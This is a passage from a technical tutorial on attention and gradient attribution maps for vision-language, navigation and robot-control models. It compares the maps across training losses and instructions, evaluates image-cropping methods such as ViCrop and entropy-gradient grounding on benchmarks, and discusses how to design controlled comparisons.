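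Here $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The final map is the row of $R$ for the position that produces the answer, restricted to the visual tokens. Like rollout, the update follows indirect routes, but only through weights that support the objective.

Setting negative values to zero before averaging prevents contributions from different heads from cancelling out. If a patch contributes +0.5 through one head and −0.5 through another, gradient times value adds up to zero, while Chefer and colleagues' method gives the patch 0.25. That makes sense if we want to see all the evidence in favour of an answer, but the score no longer estimates what happens when we remove the patch. Multiplying across layers moves the score further from that estimate, because the gradient in an early layer already includes the effects of all later layers.

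Treating the weights as independent also leaves out the competition between tokens. Such a map gives token 1 a score of 0.07, which does not show that masking the token would raise the objective by 1.14. The gradient through the key includes this competition.

LeGrad, a newer method, uses the gradient without the attention weight, so the scores in our single head would be 0.1, 2 and 0.4. Token 3 would rank above token 1 even though it received only 5% of the attention. A LeGrad map therefore shows where more attention would help, while attention times gradient shows where the model's existing attention helped. DEX-AR, another newer method, uses these gradients to separate words that depend on the image from words that follow from language alone. An attention map on its own can't do that reliably, because a word may attend to the image without using what it copies.

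## Comparing maps between objectives and between instructions

A single map is hard to judge because we rarely know what a correct one would look like. A difference between two maps is easier to interpret if only one thing changed between them. We can compare gradient maps for two objectives on the same input, or compare either gradient or attention maps for two instructions on the same image. Two robot studies from 2026 made these comparisons, one between two training losses and the other between two instructions.

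### A robot model with two losses

A *world action model* learns to control a robot and predict how the scene in front of it will change. Many of these models first generate a short video of the future, then choose movements to match it. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps video prediction as a training task but skips it when the robot acts. The model takes 190 milliseconds to choose the robot's next movements, compared with 810 for a version that generates the video first.

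Fast-WAM processes three groups of tokens: visual tokens from the current camera image, tokens for future video frames, and action tokens for the next 32 movements. Action tokens and future-frame tokens can both attend to the current image, but action tokens can't attend to the future frames. The visual tokens of the current image attend only to one another and to the instruction. Removing the future frames therefore changes nothing that the action tokens receive. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses,

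$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{future}}$$

where both terms are squared errors from flow matching and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the future loss.

On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, Fast-WAM succeeded in 91.8% of trials, and in 83.8% when trained on the action loss alone. Two versions that generate the future while acting did no better, at 90.6% and 91.3%. But *iWAM* (2026) reports that on unseen tasks and in unseen environments, Fast-WAM falls well behind the version that generates the video first. One possible reason is that the future loss adds information to the visual tokens, but the action tokens don't use it. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* looked for such unused information with gradient maps and several other tools.

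### Two gradient maps from one forward pass

The paper calls its map *training-focus attribution*. It scores each visual token by gradient times activation, multiplying each channel of the token's value vector by that channel's gradient and summing the absolute values of the products.

The researchers backpropagated both losses from a single forward pass, so only the gradients differ between the two maps. Value vectors suit this comparison because action tokens and future-frame tokens copy from them in every layer, including the last.

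We can't split an attention map between two losses in this way. Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two patches, one on the robot's gripper and one on a window. Their value vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 2). The gradient at the head's output is (1, 0) for the action loss and (1, 1) for the future loss.

| | Gripper | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Training focus, action loss | 1 | 0 |
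| Training focus, future loss | 1 | 1 |

The attention weights don't depend on either loss, so they can't show that only the future loss is sensitive to the window. Attention rollout has the same limitation, so *There is More to Attention* (2025) and *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) add gradients to produce a map for a particular class.

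Fast-WAM allows a related comparison between attention from action tokens to the image and attention from future-frame tokens to the image. But visual tokens also attend to one another, and both losses depend on this attention, which is computed with the same weights for both. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* reports no attention maps, so we don't know whether this comparison would have shown the same pattern as the gradients.

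### How the two maps separate with depth

The analysis used 800 short windows from 100 episodes of LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks such as opening a drawer. The researchers mixed signal and noise equally for the main analysis and found consistent trends on 400 windows at two other noise levels.

The two maps coincided in the shallow layers. In the deep layers, the action map narrowed to the gripper and the object it was handling, while the future map stayed spread over the whole scene, including the background. The researchers measured this as the share of each map held by its top 10% of tokens. Averaged over five tasks, the two shares were about equal in shallow layers, then the action share rose steadily with depth while the future share stayed low. The paper plots these shares but doesn't list their values. Two other models that skip future generation when acting, JEPA-WAM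 and CSWAM, showed a similar divergence.

Like any map of a loss gradient, these maps depend on the prediction error, which affects how much we can conclude from comparing them. Both scores also contain the same value vectors, so a token with a large value vector tends to score high in both maps, which makes the maps look more alike than their gradients are.

Some divergence is also likely in any model with this structure. A value vector in an early layer affects both losses partly through the same visual tokens in later layers, but one in the last layer affects the action loss only through action tokens and the future loss only through future-frame tokens. The divergence between two parts of the action loss, such as arm position and gripper opening, would be a helpful baseline.

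### Same place, different features

Two losses can be sensitive to the same patch but to different features in it. If their gradients at a token are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the norms are equal, yet the losses respond to different channels. The researchers therefore compared directions as well as locations. For each window, they summed a loss's gradients over all visual tokens, then found the eight directions that captured most of these sums across the training windows.

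In the last layer of Fast-WAM, the eight directions for each loss captured up to 45% of the squared length of that loss's gradient on new windows. Eight random directions would capture about 0.3%, because a visual hidden state has 3,072 numbers. The two losses' sets of directions were nearly perpendicular in the last layer but overlapped in shallow layers. Adding up gradients over tokens discards their location, so this result complements the maps but doesn't confirm them.

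Neither comparison shows which loss has the stronger gradient, because both remove the gradients' overall size. *CogWAM* (2026), which studies another world action model, measures agreement in direction and relative size separately. In one of its analyses, the world-prediction gradient's agreement with the action gradient fell even though its relative size rose from 0.17 to 0.53.

### Is the information there, and does the robot use it?

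A *linear probe* is a simple regression that tests whether we can read a quantity off a model's hidden states. The researchers trained probes to predict how the encoded image would change between the current frame and a future one, and scored the predictions by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. Fast-WAM's advantage over a model trained on the action loss alone was small in shallow layers and grew with depth, which shows that the future loss adds information about the future to the visual tokens.

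They then repeated the test with only the eight directions to which the action loss was most sensitive. This time the probe predicted only the main component of the change:

| Layer (of 0–29) | All features | Eight random directions | Eight action-sensitive directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| 29 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

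In 24 of the 30 layers, the action-sensitive directions scored below the 2.5th percentile of the random ones. The comparison somewhat favours the random directions, because they were drawn to follow the variation in the data and so tend to be ones along which the features vary a lot. The action-sensitive directions were not chosen this way, and we can usually predict less from features that hardly vary.

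The erasure test intervenes on the model instead of measuring gradients. The researchers took the change between the current and future frames and subtracted whatever a linear fit could predict from the correct action and the robot's state. They looked for directions in the visual tokens that encode the remainder, and removed 128 to 192 of these directions from the keys and values that action tokens read in four consecutive layers. The video part of the model ran as usual. They divided the resulting change in the robot's action by the change from drawing new noise alone, so a score of 1 means that erasure changed the action as much as new noise did.

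| Layers | Future information erased | Random directions erased |
|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 14–17 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 18–21 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 22–25 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 26–29 | 1.06 | 0.90 |

The paper concludes that erasing future information moves Fast-WAM's actions less than resampling the noise does. In this table, that holds up to layer 25 but not in the last four layers, where even random erasure moved the action almost as much as resampling the noise. In layers 18–21, erasing future information had 1.8 times the effect of random erasure, so the information is better described as "weakly used" than "unused".

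We might also expect a small effect from this target. It excludes everything about the future that is linearly related to the correct action, so even a good policy may gain little from using it. Because action tokens read from all 30 layers, layers outside the window can also supply some of what the erasure removes. However, the test can detect dependence, since the same erasure in layers 12–20 of RelayWAM, a modified model, shifted the action markedly.

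### Better results do not validate the maps

RelayWAM adds *transition layers* to the second half of Fast-WAM. They collect information from the visual tokens, guided by the instruction, the robot's state and the current draft of the action, and pass it to the action tokens. They add only 35 million parameters to a model with 6 billion. The researchers trained four versions and tested them on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, object layout and other conditions. The success rates were:

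| | Action loss only | Action and future loss |
|---|---|---|
| Without transition layers | 46.3% | 51.5% (Fast-WAM) |
| With transition layers | 56.4% | 72.0% (RelayWAM) |

The future loss added 5.2 percentage points without the transition layers and 15.6 with them. This is good evidence that future prediction helps more when the action tokens have an extra route to the visual features. The results of the probes and the erasure test are consistent with this.

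The RelayWAM comparison does not show that the gradient maps were right about which patches matter. Both maps stay on task-relevant regions in RelayWAM, but the change in architecture may have separately affected the maps and the success rate. The maps are also hard to compare between the two models because the transition layers read the visual hidden states through their own keys and values. A score computed at the original value vectors misses what the transition layers read in the same layer, so the same formula covers different routes in the two models.

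The size of the benefit also depends on the baseline. On the standard LIBERO tasks, adding the future loss to the version without transition layers raised the success rate from 81.9% to 97.6%, a gain of 15.7 points. Yuan and colleagues also reported 97.6% with both losses, but they reported 93.5% with the action loss alone, so the gain was 4.1 points. The papers used different learning-rate schedules, which may account for part of the difference in gains.

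To check the maps themselves, we would have to change individual visual tokens. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Foresight Actionable*, did this in another world action model and compared the results with attention maps. When they told the robot to put a banana in a box, the action tokens often attended to its idle left hand instead of the right hand and the banana. They replaced visual tokens one at a time with an average token and measured how much the action changed. In their example, the largest effect came from a person in the background.

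Averaged over a set of annotated scenes, replacing tokens in the area where hand and object meet moved the same model's action 8.41 times as far as replacing background tokens. The ratio was 1.95 with zero vectors as replacements and 0.99 with shuffled tokens. So the example was not typical, and the apparent importance of a region depended heavily on what replaced its tokens.

### Two instructions at one fork

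An attention map can also change when the instruction changes, because the instruction is part of the input. Qiu and colleagues compared attention maps for an apple and a banana in the same scene. *APT* (2026) kept the camera image fixed and named each of four objects in turn. In the examples shown, attention was more concentrated on the named object after training. Neither comparison included gradient maps.

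*NAVBIND* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of map on a much larger scale. It studied models that follow written directions through simulated buildings by choosing between four actions: forward, left, right and stop. The researchers found pairs of routes that are the same up to a fork, and split each route's directions at that point. They then joined the first part of one route's directions to each of the two endings. The resulting two instructions are identical up to the fork but then specify different branches, such as turning left or going up the stairs. The robot's position, current view and history are the same for both instructions. This produced 3,252 cases, which they used to test four models.

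Each branch has a reference sequence of up to four actions. The *likelihood gain* is the sequence's average log-probability per action token under the matching instruction minus its average under the other instruction, averaged over the two branches. A gain of zero means the matching instruction has no net benefit, and a gain of 0.69 means it doubles the geometric mean probability of a reference action token.

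One of the two instructions is an original text and the other is a splice, and at least one of the models, StreamVLN, predicted the reference actions better after original texts. If the original text raised the log-probability of both branches equally, one difference would increase and the other would decrease by the same amount, so their mean would not change.

To compare maps, Sun and colleagues kept the top 25% of visual tokens in each map and divided the number of tokens in both selections by the number in at least one. This overlap is 1 for identical selections and about 0.14 for random ones.

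| Model | Likelihood gain | Same actions under both instructions | Attention overlap | Gradient overlap | Attention × gradient overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 0.0127 | 85.8% | 0.860 | 0.454 | 0.773 |
| StreamVLN | 0.8360 | 32.4% | 0.602 | 0.420 | 0.456 |
| JanusVLN | 0.3643 | 30.8% | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.698 |
| FutureNav | 0.4411 | 25.5% | 0.728 | 0.786 | 0.702 |

The matching instruction made Uni-NaVid's reference actions only 1.3% more likely, while it made StreamVLN's 2.3 times as likely. The gradient column alone would make Uni-NaVid look almost as responsive to instructions as StreamVLN. Uni-NaVid's attention map fits its behaviour better, since about 92% of the selected tokens stayed the same between instructions. Uni-NaVid had the highest reported navigation success of the four models, at 56.1%, so it can reach many destinations even though the instruction has little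 effect at a fork.

### What changed along with the instruction

The gradient result for Uni-NaVid probably has more to do with the comparison than with the model. For each case, we could compute four maps:

| | Explain the actions for "left" | Explain the actions for "upstairs" |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction: turn left | A | B |
| Instruction: go upstairs | C | D |

For attention, Sun and colleagues compared A with C and B with D, changing only the instruction while keeping the reference actions fixed. For gradients, they compared A with D, which changes both the instruction and the explained actions. For Uni-NaVid and StreamVLN, which produce several actions at a time, the earlier reference actions fed to the model can also differ.

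A gradient map can therefore change even if a model ignores the instruction completely. Suppose such a model gives left, right and forward a probability of 1/3 each. The logit for left depends only on a patch with a left-hand door, the logit for right only on a patch with a right-hand door, and the logit for forward only on a patch of corridor, all with a sensitivity of 1. Then the gradient norms are:

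| | Left-hand door | Right-hand door | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining "left" | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Explaining "right" | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The brightest patch moves from one door to the other even though the instruction has no effect on the model. Comparing gradient map A with C, and B with D, would remove this problem. The study already computed the likelihoods for all four combinations, so computing the missing maps would take only two more backward passes per case.

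The gradient maps overlapped more than the attention maps in JanusVLN and FutureNav, but less in Uni-NaVid and StreamVLN. This may be because the overlaps were measured differently. JanusVLN and FutureNav choose one action at a time and see a new image after each, so Sun and colleagues compared their gradients only at the fork, for the first reference action, but averaged attention overlap over several steps. At StreamVLN's step size, both branches had the same first reference action in 754 of the 3,252 cases. In cases like these, only the instruction differs between the two gradient maps at the fork, so they may well overlap more. The gradient overlaps of JanusVLN and FutureNav are therefore not directly comparable with those of Uni-NaVid and StreamVLN.

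The gradients in this study also differ from the training-focus scores. Sun and colleagues took them with respect to the attention weights, as LeGrad does, but used absolute values, so evidence for and against an action looks the same. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) also multiplies attention by gradient, but it uses the gradient of the chosen action's logit and keeps only positive products. It scores each pair of instruction word and patch separately, to show which words link a patch to the action it supports.

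### What the attention comparison found

Since the reference actions stayed fixed in the attention comparison, its results are easier to interpret. Sun and colleagues grouped the cases by the step at which the two reference sequences first differed, and measured StreamVLN's attention overlap at each step:

| First difference | Cases | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 2,498 | 0.591 | 0.583 | **0.569** | 0.576 |
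| Step 2 | 409 | 0.610 | **0.569** | 0.574 | 0.577 |
| Step 3 | 219 | 0.657 | 0.618 | **0.578** | 0.602 |
| Step 4 | 126 | 0.679 | 0.664 | 0.637 | **0.627** |

When the sequences first differed at step 2, 3 or 4, overlap was lowest at that step. This suggests that the instruction affects attention most when the action depends on it. However, these are less than a quarter of the cases. In the largest group, overlap was lowest two steps after the sequences first differed, and overlap varies little between steps throughout.

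Another comparison kept the reference actions and the ending of the instruction fixed but changed the route the robot had taken and the text describing it. StreamVLN's attention overlap was then 0.430 and its gradient overlap 0.303, both lower than when only the ending changed. The maps were thus more sensitive to the robot's history than to the instruction for its next move, which makes it harder to read a map as the evidence for a particular instruction.

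Sun and colleagues state that overlap measures only how far the maps shift. It doesn't establish that the selected regions are relevant to the chosen branch or that they determine the action.

### Changing one thing at a time

The first step in designing a comparison is to write down what will change and what has to stay the same:

| To study the effect of | Change only | Easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
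| The objective | The number we backpropagate | Using one forward pass and the same noise for both maps |
| The instruction | The instruction text | Keeping the explained answer and the answer tokens before it fixed |
| The explained answer | The answer token or action | Keeping the instruction and the preceding tokens fixed |
| Training | The training loss | Keeping the architecture, data and training schedule fixed |
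| The history | Earlier images and actions | Matching the current view and the wording of the instruction |

If a model generates its output from random noise, both maps should use the same noise sample. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) keeps the noise and all other inputs fixed when it measures how sensitive a robot's actions are to visual features. It backpropagates from the actions themselves through all ten denoising steps. We should then repeat the comparison with other noise samples to check that the difference between the maps does not depend on a particular one.

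It also helps to measure how much the maps differ when nothing important has changed, such as between two noise draws for the same objective or two paraphrases of the same instruction. An overlap of 0.60 between the maps for "left" and "upstairs" means little if the maps for two paraphrases of "left" also overlap by 0.60.

When two factors are hard to separate, such as an instruction and the action it calls for, we should compute maps for all four combinations of two instructions and two actions. Comparing maps down a column of the table shows the effect of changing the instruction, and comparing along a row shows the effect of changing the explained action.

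We should use the same layer, tensor, scoring rule and threshold for all maps, and choose them before looking at the results. Overlaps at different thresholds are not comparable, because two random selections have an overlap of about 0.14 if each contains 25% of the tokens, but only about 0.05 if each contains 10%. A measure without a threshold is also useful, such as the fraction of attention that falls on the target, which *VLA-Trace* (2026) reports for a robot model. If the two instructions differ in length, we should first rescale attention to sum to 1 over the visual tokens, because extra words can draw attention away from the whole image.

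Finally, we should report how much the output changed alongside how much the map changed. We can tell from Uni-NaVid's likelihood gain that the instruction probably did not cause the shift in the gradient map.

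## Finding the image region behind an answer

When a model misreads a small street sign, its attention or gradient map may still mark the sign. We can then crop that region from the original photograph, enlarge it and show it to the model with the full image. To compare the two kinds of map, we can count how many more questions the model gets right with the crops from each.

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, first measured how much a perfect crop could help. They labelled the box containing each answer in TextVQA. LLaVA-1.5 answered 39.4% of questions correctly when the box covered less than 0.5% of the image, and 50.7% when it covered at least 5%. Adding a crop around the labelled box raised accuracy on the smallest text from 39.4% to 70.0%. In most layers, attention to the labelled box was well above the average for boxes of the same size, whether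 the model's answer was right or wrong.

### ViCrop and its three maps

ViCrop, a method from Zhang and colleagues, automatically selects the image crop using one of three maps, each computed for the position that predicts the first answer token.

*Relative attention* divides the attention map for the question by the map for a neutral prompt. It averages over the heads of one layer and takes two forward passes. *Gradient-weighted attention* is a form of attention times gradient that takes one forward and one backward pass. Its objective is the log-probability of the most likely token, and it sets negative gradients to zero. *Pure gradient* backpropagates the same objective to the pixels. Pixel gradients can be high in empty sky, so ViCrop masks out areas without edges before averaging the gradient norms over each patch.

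ViCrop then slides windows over the map, ranging from one to two times the model's input size (336 pixels for LLaVA-1.5). For each window size, it finds the position with the highest total score. It then picks the size whose highest total differs most from the totals at neighbouring positions.

One of the tests was V\*, a set of 191 questions about small details in very large photographs. Shrinking such a photograph to 336 pixels can erase the object the question is about, so ViCrop computes a separate map for each block of the photograph and joins the maps before choosing a crop.

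| Model | Map | TextVQA | V\* | POPE | Added GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | No crop | 47.80 | 42.41 | 85.27 | |
| | Relative attention | 55.17 | **62.30** | **87.25** | 1.16 s |
| | Gradient-weighted attention | **56.06** | 57.07 | 87.03 | 0.89 s |
| | Pure gradient | 51.67 | 46.07 | 86.06 | 2.36 s |
| InstructBLIP | No crop | 33.48 | 35.60 | 84.89 | |
| | Relative attention | 45.44 | **42.41** | 86.64 | 0.28 s |
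| | Gradient-weighted attention | **45.71** | 37.70 | **86.99** | 0.29 s |
| | Pure gradient | 42.23 | 37.17 | 86.84 | 0.60 s |

POPE's questions ask whether an object is present. Relative attention and gradient-weighted attention score close to each other on TextVQA and POPE, and the pure gradient is clearly weaker on TextVQA. Relative attention has a clear lead on V\*, but only with the block-by-block step, so the search method can matter more than the choice of map. Without that step, LLaVA-1.5 scored 47.64 with relative attention, 49.74 with gradient-weighted attention and 45.03 with the pure gradient. InstructBLIP scored 38.74 with relative attention and 42.41 with either of the others.

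The InstructBLIP gains on V\* may also be fragile. *Head-Aware Visual Cropping* (2026) reran all three versions, and the best scored 37.17, one question below the 37.69 scored without a crop.

### From entropy to a set of crops

*Entropy-Gradient Grounding*, which appeared at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2026, starts from the model's uncertainty and can select several regions:

1. Run the model on the image and question, and compute the entropy of the distribution for the first answer token.
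2. Backpropagate the entropy to the projected visual embeddings and use each token's gradient norm as its score.
3. Smooth the map with a Gaussian filter.
4. Sort the smoothed scores and draw a straight line from the lowest to the highest. The threshold is the score that lies furthest from this line. Keep all tokens at or above it.
5. Group neighbouring tokens into connected regions and rank the regions by the sum of their unsmoothed scores.
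6. Crop a tight box around each of the top two regions and add the crops to the full image.
7. Repeat the search on the full image and the crops until a stopping rule ends it, then let the model answer.

Suppose the sorted scores are 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15, 0.20, 0.80 and 1.00. The furthest point from the line is 0.20, so the three tokens with scores of at least 0.20 remain. The threshold adapts to each map without a preset percentage. However, the ranking favours large regions. Thirty tokens with a score of 0.2 total 6 and outrank four tokens with a score of 1, which total 4.

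The stopping rule measures how scattered the selected tokens are. If $P_i$ is region $i$'s share of them, the *spatial entropy* is

$$H_{\text{space}} = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

A map with two regions, one of six tokens and one of two, has a spatial entropy of 0.56, and a map with a single region has a spatial entropy of zero. The search continues as long as the spatial entropy of the most important view falls, then goes back to the previous crops when it stops falling. The rule treats a more concentrated map as a better one, although a map can concentrate on the wrong place.

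The paper's main example is a hospital table and a question about how many patients were discharged in Neurology under private service. The relative-attention map was spread out and highlighted the wrong region. With the resulting crop, the model answered 6. The entropy-gradient map concentrated on the relevant row, and the model gave the correct answer, 696.

### Results on LLaVA-1.6

| | TextVQA | V\* | DocVQA | InfoQA | POPE | GQA | RealWorldQA |
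|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crop | 65.80 | 57.59 | 64.94 | 24.66 | 87.80 | 64.14 | 58.30 |
| ViCrop, relative attention | **68.65** | 61.78 | 51.42 | 28.18 | 88.18 | **64.54** | 56.99 |
| Entropy gradient, full method | 67.96 | **73.30** | **65.07** | **33.93** | **89.31** | 63.97 | **60.39** |

InfoQA uses infographics, while GQA and RealWorldQA test more general understanding of scenes. The entropy-gradient method wins on five of the seven benchmarks. On V\*, it answered 22 more questions correctly than ViCrop. On DocVQA, it barely improved on the model without crops, so its large lead over ViCrop there comes from ViCrop's fall of 13.5 points.

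Some of the comparisons with ViCrop are less fair than they look. For LLaVA-1.5, the same table lists ViCrop's DocVQA score as 19.63, apparently a drop from 22.32. But Zhang and colleagues obtained 19.63 with a different scoring method, under which the model scored 15.97 without a crop, so ViCrop improved the score. Their paper has no DocVQA score for LLaVA-1.6 to check the 51.42 against. The table also gives ViCrop 47.64 on V\* with LLaVA-1.5, compared with 56.02 for entropy gradients. The 47.64 is ViCrop's score without the block-by-block step, and with that step it scored 62.30.

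*Entropy-Gradient Grounding* also reports gains on two other models, without testing ViCrop on them. V\* accuracy rose from 73.30 to 86.91 with Qwen2.5-VL and from 47.64 to 67.53 with InternVL3.5. The InternVL3.5 baseline seems low, since Wu, Yu and Latecki (2026) measured 51.3 in *InCue* even when they limited the image to 256 tokens. Part of the 20-point gain may come from this low baseline.

### How much comes from the search

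ViCrop makes one pass and adds one crop. The full entropy-gradient method adds two crops and can repeat the search several times. *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* varied these settings on LLaVA-1.6:

| Search | V\* | DocVQA | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crop | 57.59 | 64.94 | 0.48 s |
| One round, two crops | 60.73 | **65.42** | 2.22 s |
| Two rounds, two crops | 65.96 | 63.34 | 2.70 s |
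| Three rounds, two crops | 65.96 | 61.80 | 3.84 s |
| Stopping rule, two crops | **73.30** | 65.07 | 4.80 s |
| Stopping rule, one crop | 69.63 | 61.25 | |

After one round of search, entropy gradients answered two fewer questions correctly than ViCrop on V\*. They beat ViCrop only when the search was repeated, and the largest gain came from letting the number of rounds vary between images. Using a drop in the model's confidence in its first token to decide when to stop, instead of spatial entropy, gave a score of 70.16.

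On DocVQA, the entropy-gradient method scored 14 points more than ViCrop after one round of search. But with a single crop, it too scored lower than the model without crops. Questions about documents often require information from several places, such as a row label and a column heading, so part of ViCrop's loss may come from using only one crop. Adding a third or fourth region changed the scores only slightly. The paper doesn't test relative attention with several crops and repeated search, so we can't yet credit the gain to the gradient map itself.

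### The objective hardly matters, but the layer does

Replacing entropy with the log-probability of the most likely token changed the V\* score from 73.30 to 73.29, but both figures correspond to 140 correct answers out of 191 and differ only in rounding. On DocVQA, entropy scored 65.07 and the log-probability 64.53. We would expect small differences from the algebra of the two objectives.

Wu and colleagues replaced the entropy with a random mixture of the logits, which is unrelated to the answer. These maps selected crops about as well as entropy did, on TextVQA with LLaVA-1.5 and on V\* with LLaVA-1.6. This is probably because the last position already contains information from the patches relevant to the question, so almost any function of its output is sensitive to them. A useful crop therefore doesn't prove that an entropy map shows what makes the model uncertain.

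The choice of layer had a much larger effect:

| Layer | V\* | DocVQA | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **78.01** | 62.68 | **61.18** |
| 26 | 72.25 | 64.75 | 60.78 |
| 32 (last) | 73.30 | **65.07** | 60.39 |

Layer 20 would have added nine correct answers on V\*, but it scored below the model without crops on DocVQA. Layer 15 scored much lower there, at 50.99. Gradient maps can therefore also depend on the choice of layer, although *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* criticises attention maps for requiring one.

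The paper doesn't define "layer" in this experiment, and its pseudocode mentions only the visual embeddings. The visual outputs of layer 32 receive no gradient, so the researchers may have used each layer's input instead. Or they may have computed an early prediction from each layer's hidden state and backpropagated its entropy to the projected embeddings. In that case, "layer 32" would be the method in the formulas, but the paper never mentions early predictions. We can reproduce the main method with the full model's prediction and the projected embeddings. The layer-20 result is harder to reproduce because we don't know which tensor it refers to.

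The position of the token mattered less, and the first token has the advantage of requiring no generation beforehand.

### Tight regions and useful crops

The paper's appendix compares the selected regions with the hand-labelled boxes in TextVQA. Overlap is the area that a region and a box share, divided by the total area they cover. On LLaVA-1.6, it was 0.29 for entropy gradients and 0.14 for ViCrop. Yet ViCrop had slightly higher accuracy on TextVQA.

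These results are compatible because ViCrop's windows can't be small. If a 100 × 40 pixel word lies inside a 336 × 336 pixel crop, the overlap is less than 0.04, even though the crop contains the whole word. A high overlap shows that a region is tight, but for answering questions it matters more that the crop contains the evidence and enlarges it enough.

The appendix also compares the method with ZoomEye, which searches parts of the image without using a map, guided by the model's confidence. On LLaVA-1.5, ZoomEye scored 72.25 on V\*, compared with 56.02 for entropy gradients, so a systematic search can find small objects that a map misses. Entropy gradients did better on text and document questions, scoring 52.78 to ZoomEye's 46.68 on TextVQA and 33.70 to 24.61 on DocVQA.

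### The same crop rule for every map

Wu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They limited the full image to 576 visual tokens and added one crop, chosen by the same rule for every map. The table shows the results for a window half as wide and half as high as the image. Accuracy is the average over V\* and two other high-resolution image benchmarks. Without a crop, it was 53.7%.

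| Map | V\* crops containing the target | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relative attention, default layer | 48.7% | 58.4% |
| Relative attention, tuned layer | 78.0% | 64.7% |
| Entropy gradient | 74.9% | 63.0% |
| Attention × entropy gradient | **83.2%** | **65.4%** |

The entropy gradient clearly beat relative attention at its default layer, 17, but not at its best layer, 19, so a shift of two layers made a large difference. Zhang and colleagues had found much less sensitivity in LLaVA-1.5, where averaging over all layers worked as well as their selected layer. Wu and colleagues tuned the layer on the test benchmarks, so the tuned result is optimistic for anyone without labelled questions. *Beyond Static Cropping* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by adapting the layer instead of using a fixed one.

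A simpler attention map also did well without such tuning. Wu and colleagues averaged attention over all heads and all text positions after the image, in the upper half of the model except the last two layers. With the image at 576 tokens, the best half-size window on this map contained the target in 78.5% of V\* questions, compared with 72.8% for the entropy gradient and 28.2% for a random window. At full resolution, the attention map reached 90.1% and the entropy gradient 89.0%. Multiplying the two maps raised the rate to 83.2% at 576 tokens and 91.6% at full resolution. The maps make partly different mistakes, and their product is high only where both maps are high.

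### What the crop adds

Most of the gain from cropping to the labelled region typically remains even when the crop adds no detail. Wu and colleagues cropped the region from the shrunken image the model had already seen and enlarged it. Across 32 settings, this blurred crop gave a median of 85% of the gain from a sharp crop of the original photograph. On V\* with Qwen2.5-VL, the sharp crop was only 0.5 points better. A crop of the same size from elsewhere in the image added at most 1.6 points on V\*.

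The crop's location therefore matters a lot, but much of the crop's benefit comes from giving more weight to information the model already has. This qualifies Zhang and colleagues' explanation that the model attends to the right region but can't perceive the details.

A model may also ignore its crop. *Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (2026) tested models trained to crop images by replacing their crops with either the correct region or random noise. If a model uses the crop, the correct region should improve its answers and noise should make them worse. The paper concludes that training with crops no sharper than the full image had left the model relying on the full image. The same check is useful for any cropping method, because if replacing the crop doesn't change the answer, the answer can't be used to judge whether the crop was in the right place.

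A correct crop doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* shows cases where the model misread a detailed crop of the right region. The method can also fail when the model isn't sensitive to the relevant region, which happens more often with LLaVA-1.5 than with stronger models in the paper's examples. ViCrop has particular trouble with counting and spatial relations because it can focus on only one region.

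### When the backward pass is worth paying for

A method that needs a backward pass can still be faster than one that doesn't. In ViCrop's timings on LLaVA-1.5, gradient-weighted attention was faster than relative attention because it replaces the second forward pass with a backward pass. Repeating the search adds more time. In a separate timing on RealWorldQA, the entropy-gradient method took 1.00 to 2.04 seconds for one round and 2.98 to 3.37 seconds with the stopping rule, depending on the model.

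If attention weights are available, the averaged attention map from Wu and colleagues is a sensible starting point, since it finds the target about as often as the entropy gradient and needs no backward pass. With a few hundred labelled questions, we can also tune the layer and crop size. At its best settings, relative attention averaged 66.8% in Wu and colleagues' tests, against 65.2% for entropy gradients. For a system that answers a large number of questions, a small trained cropping model may be better. *CropVLM* (2025) uses one with 256 million parameters, trained on 62,000 examples.

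A gradient map is a better choice when the software doesn't return attention weights. *FOCUS* lists as a drawback that some earlier cropping methods don't work with efficient attention implementations. A gradient map is also worth adding to an attention map when the model sees a shrunken image. In Wu and colleagues' tests, multiplying the two maps brought the target into the window for nine more of the 191 V\* questions at 576 tokens, but only three more at full resolution.

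Many questions need no crop. With Qwen2.5-VL, the full entropy-gradient method added 13.6 points on V\* but only 0.35 on DocVQA, and it lowered accuracy on GQA by 1.5. Searching only when the model is unsure can save time. Wu and colleagues tried this with a related method that shifts the model's attention instead of adding a crop. Running it only on the third of questions where the two most likely answers were closest in probability preserved 92% of the gain. They didn't test this rule for cropping, but it needs only the probabilities from the first forward pass, so trying it would take little extra compute.

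## Testing whether a map is faithful

A map can lead to a useful crop without showing what the model relied on. Testing its faithfulness means changing the image or the model and checking whether the output responds as the map predicts. The tests that take the least compute should come first, because a map that fails them doesn't need the others.

### A random map as a control

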